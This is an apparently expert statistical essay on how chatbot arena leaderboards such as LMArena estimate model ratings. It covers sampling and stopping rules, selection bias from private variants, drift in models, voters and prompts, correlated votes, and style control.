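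Rarely matched pairs also widen the intervals, as they probably do for Arena's older models. If a model has 1,000 votes against each of 50 equal opponents and only 10 votes against one more, weighting all 51 pairs equally raises the standard error of its rating from 1.6 points to 2.6. The wider interval correctly reflects the uncertainty, but an arena might reasonably leave such a pair out or limit its weight, and accept that the rating then estimates a slightly different quantity.

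### Pairing and stopping that depend on earlier votes

When leading models are given extra battles, a model's early luck affects how many more votes it gets. Suppose a new model gets 1,000 votes, which gives a standard error of 11 points, and gets another 9,000 only if its rating is then above a threshold equal to its true rating. If its early rating is too high, the error averages 8.8 points, and the later votes reduce it to 0.9. If its early rating is too low, the model gets no more votes and its rating stays 8.8 points too low on average. Across both cases, the final rating averages about 4 points too low.

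Arena's actual rule is less abrupt, but its effect is in the same direction. Weights based on how often a pair appears cannot remove the bias, because they treat all votes on that pair alike. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the pair's selection probability at that moment could in principle remove it, if that probability is never zero. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS used this kind of weight for pairwise win rates, but it used one fixed probability per pair for the ratings.

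Some adaptive sampling rules have less of this problem. The rule LMSYS proposed in that paper picks pairs according to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for their win rate. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes gets chosen about 32 times as often as one with 1,000. The choice depends mostly on the number of votes and hardly at all on who won them, so a lucky streak has little effect on how often a model is sampled.

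Arena tests a new public model until it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating "stabilizes", a term it does not define. A rating can look stable long before it is accurate. Between 1,000 and 1,100 votes, a fitted rating typically moves by about 3 points, although its standard error is still close to 11 points.

LMArena's policy of May 2025 was more specific, but in one respect worse, because chance could end testing early. Testing stopped after 3,000 votes, or sooner if the confidence interval was narrow enough to distinguish a model from its neighbors. Suppose a new model is exactly as strong as a neighbor whose rating is already well known, and the arena checks a 95% confidence interval at ten evenly spaced points during testing. The chance that at least one check separates the two is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single check. If this happened at 1,000 votes, the new model would enter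 the list at least 22 points away from its equal.

The damage is temporary if the model keeps collecting votes afterwards. A stopping rule based only on the number of votes, or on the width of the confidence interval, would prevent most of it. Arena's current rule that nobody can pause or end the test of a public model also helps, because it prevents a developer from stopping at a favorable moment. That rule doesn't cover unreleased models, which their developers may withdraw.

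### Private variants, sampling rates and retirements

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of these practices. It combines several data sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper says the study grew out of that experience.

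*The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main arena from January to March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the image arena. Developers could see the results and did not have to publish a variant that did badly. The conference version of the paper describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then released a model that ranked second.

The arena sampled models very unevenly. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the startup Reka's maximum was 3.3%. At these rates, one model can collect ten times as many votes as another in the same period, so its standard error will be about a third as large. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

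*The Leaderboard Illusion* also raises the concern that developers could train on arena data. In its experiment, replacing 70% of a small model's fine-tuning data with arena data raised the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena. The fine-tuned model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The experiment used an AI judge rather than human voters, so it is only indirect evidence about arena ratings. If developers do gain from such training, the ratings measure something narrower than general quality, which is a separate problem from noise.

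The paper found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and between 87% and 89% of open ones. In a small simulation with four models and two types of prompt, Singh and colleagues removed one model halfway through, just as the mix of prompts changed. The final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four models stayed.

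That simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking. It does not show how much this happened on Arena, because its win rates were invented and one of them changed from 90% to 20% between prompt types. Removing a retired model's battles would not fix the problem. Arena keeps them in the fit because they still contain information about the remaining models, which is right if Bradley–Terry holds. If it does not, the old battles tie current ratings to opponents from two years ago.

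Arena disputed several of these points. It wrote that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the paper had put the figure at 8.8%. Most of this gap comes from different definitions of "open", since the published version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with only open weights, or 38.6% together. Arena also argued that all developers could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It confirmed that it samples the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use.

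### How much the best of several variants gains

Singh and colleagues tested private submission on the arena by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The same noise means that a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

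The gain grows with the number of variants. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is too high on average by the standard error times the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For ten variants, the expected maximum is 1.54, so with a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the ten scores is 7.7 points too high on average.

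| Equal variants tested | Excess with a standard error of 5 points | Excess with a standard error of 11 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 12.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 16.9 points |
| 27 | 10.0 points | 22.0 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 24.7 points |

The published standard error would still be 5 points, because the winner's own votes contain no information about the nine variants that lost. A 95% interval around the highest of the ten ratings contains the winner's true rating only about 78% of the time.

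The two sides gave very different estimates of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena estimated around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula gives a result close to Arena's. At 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so the excess for 50 variants is 14 points, or about 12 if a quarter to a third of the votes are ties.

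Luck alone cannot explain the larger figures. For the best of 10 variants to stand out by 100 points, the variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and for the best of 20 to stand out by 50, about 27. Both are far more than chance produces with thousands of votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that a benchmark is meant to pick out the variant voters prefer, and that selection is a bias only when it picks a lucky one. If the 20 variants' scores have a standard deviation of 27 points and the chance error is 6.3, luck accounts for only about 3 of the 50 points.

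Arena is right about the statistics, but this does not settle whether the practice is fair. Singh and colleagues also entered two finalist versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that their own tests had rated as similar. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of 2.2 standard errors, which was probably not all luck. A developer with 27 attempts can find the version that arena voters like best, while one with a single attempt has to guess. The resulting score may accurately measure what voters prefer and still be weak evidence of which company makes better models.

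### What Arena changed

If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally strong variants after 3,000 votes each, its score is 9.8 points too high on average. After 2,000 more votes, the excess falls to 5.9 points if the fit uses all 5,000. Using only the new votes removes the bias but gives a standard error of 7.8 points instead of 4.9.

In May 2025, LMArena began to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release, but only if the arena had tested more than ten models in parallel beforehand, so a developer could test ten variants without triggering the label. Since September 2025, the site has labeled the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy has no stated rule for removing the early votes from the fit at that point, but Arena can remove them. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated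 Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its more specialized leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

The arena also changed its rules after a dispute over Llama 4. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the arena in April 2025 was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. For models tested before their release, the arena now requires written confirmation that the tested version is identical to the one the developer will release, and it removes the score if they differ.

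Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, but it now promises to release less of its data. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, without the prompts, from July of that year. In the April 2026 version, it promises only portions of the data. Outsiders need the complete counts for every pair to check what the reweighting does and to see which models have rarely been compared with each other.

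None of these rules can remove the selection bias that comes from sorting models by rating. If ten public models are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the top rating is also 7.7 points too high on average, even if no developer tested anything in private. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines this winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks that score models on fixed sets of tasks. Its correction lowered the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 benchmarks, and the leading group contained more than one model on 12. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, as it does with the number of votes in an arena.

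## When models, voters or prompts change during the count

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each model one rating for all its votes. If a model's true rating changes while votes are being collected, the fitted rating is roughly the average of the true ratings over the period, with more weight on weeks that had more votes. For example, if a model improves steadily by 20 points over 10,000 battles against equal opponents, its fitted rating will be about 10 points below its current true rating. The fit's standard error, 3.5 points, is correct for the average, but the 95% interval contains the current true rating only about 18% of the time.

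More votes over the same period make this worse. With 40,000 votes, the interval shrinks to ±3.4 points and almost never contains the current rating. The sandwich standard error does not reveal the problem, because it depends on the size of the squared surprises. A 10-point error in the predicted rating gap changes the expected score by only 1.4 percentage points, which adds less than 0.1% to the squared surprises.

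### How a rating can move while the weights stay fixed

A model's true rating depends on the conditions it is rated under, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose model A is 100 points better than model B at coding and 50 points worse at everything else. If 30% of the prompts are about coding, A trails B by 6 points overall. If the share rises to 50%, A leads by 24 points.

Singh and colleagues found long-term shifts in the categories of Arena's prompts and in what people use the models for. They expect a Bradley–Terry fit to stay robust to these shifts if the arena keeps sampling every model, because each model is then tested on the same changing mix of prompts. But Arena retires models, and a retired model's rating reflects only the prompts submitted while it was active.

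Newer models may also have an advantage on newer prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on data from an earlier setting with models trained on data from the same setting as the test prompts, using GPT-4o to choose between their answers. As the number of months between training and testing grew, the prompts shifted further and the earlier models did worse. This suggests that a fixed model gradually does worse against models trained on current prompts, though the experiment gives no figure in rating points for a human-judged arena.

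Changes in A's opponents also affect A's rating. Suppose a tenth of A's battles are against a hosted model that its developer has made worse without announcing it. That opponent's fitted rating also reflects battles from before the change. If it is 30 points above the opponent's strength when A meets it, A's rating comes out about 3 points too high.

### Voters who became harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether voters change. They tracked the verdicts on each pair of models over time, using 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models with fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period.

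Harder prompts explain little of this. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts reduced the rise only to 1.63 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the later verdict was harsher by 2.30 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The log lists voters by network address, so "the same voter" may sometimes be two people, but that would not create a trend by itself.

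The voters' choice between the two answers was steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the decisive votes, and that share showed no trend. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relative verdicts used for the rankings held steady while the absolute ones drifted.

The ratings may still have changed. Chatbot Arena's code counted a "both are bad" vote as a tie, and more ties bring ratings closer together. The share of decisive votes fell by about 14.5 percentage points between January and mid-August 2024. If the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes throughout, a typical gap between two unchanged models would have shrunk from about 83 points to 65, but would have stayed the same in a fit that excluded ties.

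The steady 66.5% also has limits as evidence. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the 95% interval for its change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, and a change of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 15 rating points on a scale without ties. The figure pools many pairs, so gains for some models could hide losses for others. The share also fell during 2023, and from December on it was 4 to 6 percentage points below its May 2023 level, although the early months had few votes on a small set of models.

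### Two versions of GPT-4

In December 2023, when Chatbot Arena moved to a Bradley–Terry fit, LMSYS separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one model. The arena had served the March version, gpt-4-0314, until June 27, 2023, when the service switched automatically to the June version, gpt-4-0613. The fit rated the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152. A single rating would have fallen somewhere between these and been inaccurate for both versions.

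LMSYS offered three explanations. The users' prompts or voting could have changed around July. The March version had no battles against models that joined later, which could have made the comparison unfair. People may also really have preferred the older version.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar update, and its June version rated slightly higher than the earlier one, at 1112 against 1106. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because ratings are relative. A new mix of users would lower GPT-4's rating only if it suited GPT-4 less than other models, and it need not have affected GPT-3.5 in the same way.

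To settle the question, LMSYS put the March version back online and matched it directly against the June version. After 1,000 new votes, it reported that the old version's performance was "still robust". If the two versions had been equally good, the new votes should have put the March version 49 points lower than before. With a standard error of 11 points, 1,000 votes were enough to detect a drop that large, but they left the size of the gap between the versions uncertain by about 20 points either way.

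The gap later shrank but did not disappear. A ranking from late March 2024, shown in the Tom's Guide article *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, has the March version at 1185 from 33,499 votes and the June version at 1158 from 51,860. The simple formula gives the 27-point gap a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could not explain it even if the real standard error were twice as large. By then, both versions had received votes in the same months and against the same newer models.

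The third explanation was right, but it probably accounted for only about half of the original 49-point gap. The other 22 points could have come from changes in users and opponents, or partly from chance in the first rating. The 1185 rating still included votes from before the switch, so the gap in the new votes alone was probably smaller than 27 points. The older version should score 57% against the newer one with a 49-point gap and 54% with a 27-point gap.

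Direct battles between two versions of a model are good evidence of which version people prefer, but a rating gap measured this way is not comparable with gaps between unrelated models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that Arena votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as their Bradley–Terry scores predict. If this factor multiplies the rating gap, a 27-point difference looks like 37 points in direct battles.

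### Battles inside ordinary chats

Arena's changes can move ratings too. In March 2026, it began converting 10% of direct-chat sessions, in which a person talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat, according to Arena (2026). Votes from these battles began to count toward the rankings on May 12, and Arena planned to add those cast earlier over the following month.

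These chats have longer and harder prompts than ordinary battles, with more coding and instruction following, and the two models have to continue an existing conversation. Arena warned that the scores of models active since March might shift slightly.

The fit has one extra term for the bias toward the answer on the left and one for the bias toward the company behind the earlier replies. In the simplest form, if A is the model on the left,

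log-odds of A winning = (rating of A − rating of B)/s + b₁ × direct + b₂ × same company

Here "direct" is 1 for a converted chat and 0 otherwise. "Same company" is +1 if only A comes from the company behind the earlier replies, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates b₁ and b₂ together with the ratings.

The company bias distorts the ranking more than the position bias does. If the arena puts models on the left and right at random, the position bias mostly averages out. Even a position bias worth 50 points would shrink a true 100-point gap to just 98. The company bias does not average out, because it helps companies whose models people already use a lot. Suppose it is worth 30 points and a third of all votes come from chats with earlier replies. If one company's models wrote those replies in 40% of these chats and another's in 2%, the first company's models would gain almost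 4 points on the second's without the correction.

A single number for company bias may be too simple, because the advantage could differ between companies and between users. Some people chat with a company's models because they like how those models write, and for them part of the "bias" is a real preference. Neither term corrects for the different prompts. A model that is good at coding gains from the new votes, but models that Arena retired before March 2026 received none of them.

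### Rescoring after a model or its hosting changes

Arena gave no reason for recalculating Claude Fable 5's scores from votes cast since July 1, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company restored access to the model that day, after suspending it for all users on June 12 because the US government had imposed export controls on it.

The model that returned may not have behaved exactly as before. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* describes blocked requests going to Claude Opus 4.8. If this also happened to requests from Arena, some votes on claude-fable-5 were about Opus 4.8's answers.

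Discarding old votes removes a possible bias but increases the random error. Suppose a model has m votes from before a change and n from after it, and the change moved its true rating by d points. Pooling all the votes gives a bias of d × m/(m + n) and a variance of 4s²/(m + n), while the new votes alone have no bias and a variance of 4s²/n. Comparing the mean squared errors shows that pooling is better when

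d < 2s × √(1/m + 1/n)

The right side is the standard error of the measured difference between the old and new votes. With 1,000 old votes and 3,000 new ones, it is 12.7 points, so an arena should keep the old votes after a change that probably moved the rating by only a few points, and discard them after a change that moved it by 30 points.

Hosting can affect a model's rating even if the weights are the same. On August 4, 2026, Arena changed the scores of two image models, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image and its agentic version, to reflect the models' native endpoints instead of those of the hosting company fal.ai. An endpoint is the online service that receives the prompt and returns the answer. In a similar case in September 2025, Arena instead listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because their hosting differed. Separate entries are safer when the size of the difference is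 unknown, because the votes can then be used to measure it.

Sometimes Arena changes who votes. In May 2026, it updated the score of OpenAI's gpt-image-2 to reflect its full user base. In its video arenas, people on the chat service Discord could vote on videos made from other people's prompts. After moving these arenas to its own website, Arena let only the author of a prompt vote. An author knows what the prompt was meant to produce, so the newer votes may measure something different from the older ones.

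Other changes affect the whole log at once. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter against repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes, and another against prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, which removes less than 4%. It said its new data pipeline in January 2026 had a minimal effect on the rankings, but warned of larger score changes for models with few votes. The changelog usually lists which scores changed, but not by how much. Ratings from before and after such a change are not comparable, even if the model and its voters stayed the same. Arena could solve this by publishing both the old and new versions of the ratings, computed from the same votes, on the day of each change.

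### Testing for drift

The most direct test compares old and new votes on the same pair of models. With n battles in each period, the measured change in the rating gap has a standard error of about 491/√n points. For a thousand battles in each period, that is 15.5 points, so only a change of about 30 points or more stands out. Few pairs have that many votes, so an arena will usually have to combine evidence from many opponents.

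A second method is to fit the ratings separately for each month. Each fit has its own zero point, which shifts when models enter or leave, so the monthly ratings need an anchor, such as the average rating of several models whose weights don't change. A model with 3,000 battles a month has a standard error of 6.3 points in each fit. Over a year, its highest monthly rating will be about 21 points above its lowest on average, even if nothing has changed. To test for drift beyond this noise, an arena can divide each monthly rating's distance from the model's average for the year by its standard error, square the results and add them up. Without drift, the total for twelve months should be around 11.

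A time term uses the votes more efficiently if the change is gradual. It is another column in the fit, which lets a model's rating rise or fall in a straight line. If the votes come in evenly against equal opponents, the total change over the period has a standard error of

√12 × 2s/√n

or about 3.5 times the standard error of the rating itself. For 10,000 votes, that is 12 points. A drift of 10 points per 10,000 battles reaches two standard errors only after about 18,000 battles, when the fitted rating is already 9 points behind.

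Tang and colleagues tested for drift using online Elo, whose ratings depend on the order of the games. They computed the ratings in the original order and in 100 random orders. In chess, the original ratings were a clear outlier (p = 0.01). Changes in strength or in pairings could have caused this, and the test does not distinguish between them. Shuffling results only within each pair of models would keep the pairings in place and isolate the changes in strength.

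In all these tests, a single week's disturbance can look like a trend, because an unusual group of visitors or a temporary fault on the site affects many votes at once. When Chen and colleagues allowed for shocks shared by all votes in the same week, the standard error of their main result rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points a month. Their result was large enough to stand out from this larger error, but a weaker drift might not be.

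### How many recent votes to use

The simplest way to follow a moving rating is to fit only the most recent votes. Suppose the true rating moves steadily by r points per battle, and the arena uses each model's last n battles. The fitted rating describes the middle of that window, so it lags by rn/2 points. Adding the square of the lag to the random error gives

mean squared error = (rn/2)² + 4s²/n

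A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. At the best length, a small change in n leaves the total unchanged, which means that r²n/2 = 4s²/n² and therefore

best n = 2(s/r)^(2/3)

For a drift of 10 points per 10,000 battles, r is 0.001 and the best window is about 6,200 battles. The lag is then 3.1 points, the standard error 4.4, and the typical total error 5.4, exactly the same as for online Elo with the best constant K. The table compares the best window with a fit to all the votes of a model with 43,000 battles, roughly the average on Arena.

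| Drift per 10,000 battles | Best window | Typical error | Typical error using all 43,000 votes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 28,900 battles | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 3 points | 13,900 battles | 3.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 points | 6,200 battles | 5.4 points | 21.6 points |
| 30 points | 3,000 battles | 7.8 points | 64.5 points |

The standard error of the full fit is 1.7 points in every row, but it describes the uncertainty well only if the drift is close to zero.

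The window only needs to be roughly the right length. Halving the best length raises the error by 19% and doubling it raises the error by 29%, so it is better to err on the short side. However, a short window can leave too few battles between some models to connect their ratings reliably, and it also makes the opponents' ratings less certain.

An arena cannot choose the window length by looking for drift inside the window, because at the best length the change within it is only about 0.4 times the standard error of a time term's estimate of that change, whatever the value of r. The arena has to estimate r from a longer stretch of the log, or by replaying the votes with different window lengths and seeing which best predicts the next votes.

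The gap in the 2024 votes shrank by about 2.4 points a month, which is a rough guide to r. If a rating moves that fast and the model has 10,000 battles a month, the best window is about 16,000 battles, or seven weeks.

If the drift follows a straight line, fitting a time term is more accurate than using any window. The arena can then use all the votes and take the rating at the end of the line, which has twice the usual standard error. For a model with 43,000 battles, that standard error is 3.4 points, compared with an error of 5.4 points for the best window at a drift of 10 points per 10,000 battles. But a straight line is a strong assumption over months or years, and if the drift stops or reverses, the fit is least accurate at the end of the line. After a sudden known change, such as a new version under the old name, starting a new entry is better than either method.

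### Fitting a rating history

In early 2024, when many people complained that GPT-4 had become worse, the user cmp-nct asked in *Re-evaluate GPT-4 ! Add a ELO-graph over time to the leaderboard* for a chart of daily ratings. Fitting each day separately would be too noisy, since the rating of a model with 100 battles a day has a standard error of 35 points. A time-varying Bradley–Terry fit produces a smoother history by sharing information between neighboring days.

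*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the field, cites several dynamic versions of the model. A simple version fits the ratings separately for each date but weights every vote by how close it is to that date. This is a sliding window with soft edges, and for past dates it can use votes from both sides. Another version gives each model a rating for every day and adds a penalty to the usual fit:

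total loss from the votes + Σ (change in rating from one day to the next)² / (2Q)

where Q is the expected variance of a day's drift, in the same squared units as the rating changes. A small Q keeps the history nearly flat, and a large one lets it follow every lucky streak. Whole-History Rating works on this principle. In the same discussion as cmp-nct's request, someone asked how to choose its drift setting. The arena can choose the value that best predicts votes it has left out of the fit.

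Such a fit estimates past ratings more precisely than the current one. If the true rating wanders by 10 points per 10,000 battles, the typical error is 5.9 points for the latest rating and 4.2 for one in the middle of a long history, because the fit can use votes from both before and after it. The most recent part of the curve will therefore change as new votes arrive.

A rating history does not show why a model's rating changed, but comparisons with models whose weights are fixed can narrow down the cause. If a hosted model falls against all of the fixed models while their ratings relative to one another stay steady, the hosted model has probably changed. If the fixed models' relative ratings also shift, the voters or prompts are more likely causes. Chen and colleagues used fixed models in a similar way to study "both are bad" votes. Among eighteen models with many votes, the share of these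 votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. After they subtracted the monthly changes seen in other models' battles, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

Even models with fixed weights are imperfect anchors, because a company can change the instructions or the length limit it runs them with. Chen and colleagues checked for such changes by looking at answer length, and found that the "both are bad" share still rose by 1.16 points a month among models whose answer length had stayed stable. An arena already records every answer, so this check would take little extra work, and operators could use it to spot a changed model before enough votes have come in to show the change.

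## Votes that are not independent or not reliable

The usual standard errors treat every vote as a separate draw, which is right only if the surprise in one vote (the actual score minus the expected one) doesn't help predict the surprise in the next. But people can vote on Arena as often as they like, and someone who dislikes a model's style will probably vote against it again.

### Several votes from one person

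Suppose one person votes in m battles that all include the same model. Each surprise has variance h, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances, each equal to h, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρh:

variance of the sum = mh × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the votes were independent, the variance would be mh, so correlation multiplies it by the expression in brackets. If all the votes on a model come in groups like this, the variance of its rating rises by the same factor.

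For example, if ρ = 0.05, the variance rises by 20% and the standard error by about 10% when votes come in groups of five. In groups of 50, the variance is 3.45 times as large, so 1,000 votes are equivalent to only about 290 independent ones. However often one person votes on a model, their votes are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent votes, which is 20 here.

Nobody has published a value of ρ for Arena. If it were 0.05, voters' personal win rates for either of two evenly matched models would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, or about 78 rating points.

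Votes add up in this way only if they involve the same model and lean the same way on it. If an arena draws evenly from 100 models, someone who votes 50 times sees each model about once, so even strong preferences barely affect the variance of any one model's rating. A preference for long answers can still raise the ratings of several long-winded models together, so their errors are correlated.

Early Chatbot Arena voters cast few votes each on average. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reports about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, or 2.8 per address, spread over 22 models. But this average doesn't show the effect of heavy voters. When group sizes differ, the m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of votes. If 900 people vote once on a model and two people vote 50 times each, m is 5.9 and the variance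 rises by about 25% at ρ = 0.05, although the average is only 1.1 votes per person.

LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations along with figures on repeat voting within sessions, each of which is one continuous conversation. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. The site draws new models after each vote, so if the draws were even, even that session would include each of the dataset's 53 models only four or five times. But one person can start many sessions, so session lengths understate how often people vote.

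Votes in a session are also linked because the winning answer becomes part of the context for the next two models. When LMArena counted all votes instead of only the first in each session, every Gemini model's score fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. LMArena used only first votes to describe its users' prompts, to avoid over-representing individual sessions, but its ratings count all votes.

### Resampling whole users or prompts

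The sandwich standard error can allow for correlated votes without an estimate of ρ. Instead of squaring each surprise separately, it adds up each user's surprises first and then squares the total:

Σ over users of (Σ over the user's votes of w × (score − p))²

This replaces the sum of squared surprises in the earlier formula. Suppose a user casts two votes on a model with weight 1, and both surprises are +0.5. Squaring them separately adds 0.5 to the sum, but squaring their total adds 1. If one surprise is +0.5 and the other is −0.5, squaring their total adds 0. Across many users with independent votes, these cases balance out. If users have consistent leanings, surprises with the same sign are more common and the standard error grows.

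The bootstrap can be corrected similarly by drawing whole users at random, with all their votes. Both methods also work for prompts, and both need many groups, none of which dominates the data. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses the sandwich version. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups AI judges' verdicts by prompt, and in its simulations the 95% intervals contained the true win probabilities 94.4% to 95.2% of the time.

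*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) measured the effect of this grouping on a benchmark where four AI models propose research ideas. Each of the 200 research contexts has six comparisons, one for every pair of models. Resampling whole contexts made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. Each model appears in three of a context's six comparisons, so by the formula above, ρ was between about 0.12 and 0.31. The correlation is probably lower in an arena, because in this benchmark one weak proposal can lose all three of its comparisons. In Arena's data, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

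No published study seems to have resampled public arena votes by user or session, although two datasets would allow it. LMSYS's 2023 dataset, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, contains 33,000 conversations with anonymized user IDs. LMArena's 2025 release includes an evaluation_session_id, which groups votes by conversation, not by person. To estimate ρ, a researcher could fit the ratings, find pairs of votes by the same user on the same model, and average the products of their surprises.

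Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) come closest to grouping votes by user in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The data have no user or session IDs, so they resampled whole weeks instead. This widened the interval for the estimated effect of bold text on votes by about 30%, but hardly changed it in a fuller model. They warn that weekly resampling is no substitute for grouping votes by user.

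### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Votes from the same user can also lean the same way because they concern the same subject. Suppose a model is 40 points above its overall rating on coding prompts and 40 points below it on writing prompts, and each user asks about only one of these. This alone makes ρ about 0.013, which raises the variance by 65% in groups of 50 votes.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) let each model's strength depend on the prompt. Every model gets a constant and one slope for each feature of the prompt, such as its length. They compute confidence intervals for the differences in strength between models, and consider the order of two models settled only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. A model's possible ranks follow from how many models are clearly above and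 below it.

Their study of prompt length used five models from a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes. There are ten pairs of models, and the published ranges of ranks imply how many pairs had a settled order at each length:

| Prompt length in tokens (word pieces) | Possible ranks of GPT-4-1106 | Pairs with a settled order |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 to 88 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| 131 to 240 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
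| 240 to 351 | 1 to 2 | 5 of 10 |
| 470 to 974 | 1 to 3 | 2 of 10 |
| Over 1,127 | 1 to 5 | 0 of 10 |

The estimated ranking of the five models changes with prompt length, but no two models had clearly different slopes, so the data do not establish that length changes the order. Nor do they establish that the models are equally good at long prompts. The method fits a straight line to each model's strength as a function of prompt length, and the error of that line grows far from the typical length.

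The evidence that rankings depend on subject matter is stronger. Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked ten newer models in the 140,000-vote release separately under ten tags, such as code, math and creativity. Qwen-Max ranked 1st on code (possible ranks 1 to 4) but 10th on prompts tagged only as specific (6 to 10). Grok-4 ranked 1st on specific prompts, with no other rank possible, but 9th on problem solving (6 to 10). Neither model's two ranges overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most other differences were less clear, and the ranges imply that only about 12 to 24 of the 45 pairs of models had a clear order, depending on the tag.

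Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The study splits conversations with several votes into separate comparisons and treats them as independent. Each of the 100 ranges also has its own 5% chance of being wrong. The rankings describe prompts with exactly one tag, while real prompts often have several.

Sampling error and a change in prompts are easy to confuse because both make two rankings disagree. With more votes, disagreement from sampling error would tend to disappear, while disagreement from different prompts would become clearer. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) make a similar distinction for benchmarks with many tasks. They compute one range for a model's rank on each task and another for its rank on a new task. In their simulations, the range for a new task did not narrow as they added more tasks, because the models' true ranks differ from task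 to task.

An overall Arena rating measures how well a model does on the average prompt on the site. A programmer is better off using the coding ranking, even though its errors are larger. A category with a tenth of the votes has standard errors about three times as large. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) presents a method that reduces these errors by sharing information between related categories. On Arena data with ten categories and thirty models, the method identified the top models better than fitting each category separately when votes were scarce.

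### Style control

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Style control adds columns to the Bradley–Terry fit for differences between the two answers in length, bold text, lists and similar features, so the ratings exclude whatever these differences explain.

In the French data, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 30 rating points, after accounting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length, vocabulary and other language features, the advantage fell to 11%, or 18 points, because longer answers tend to have more bold text.

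Adjustments of this size change the ranking a lot. Controlling for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th and gpt-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

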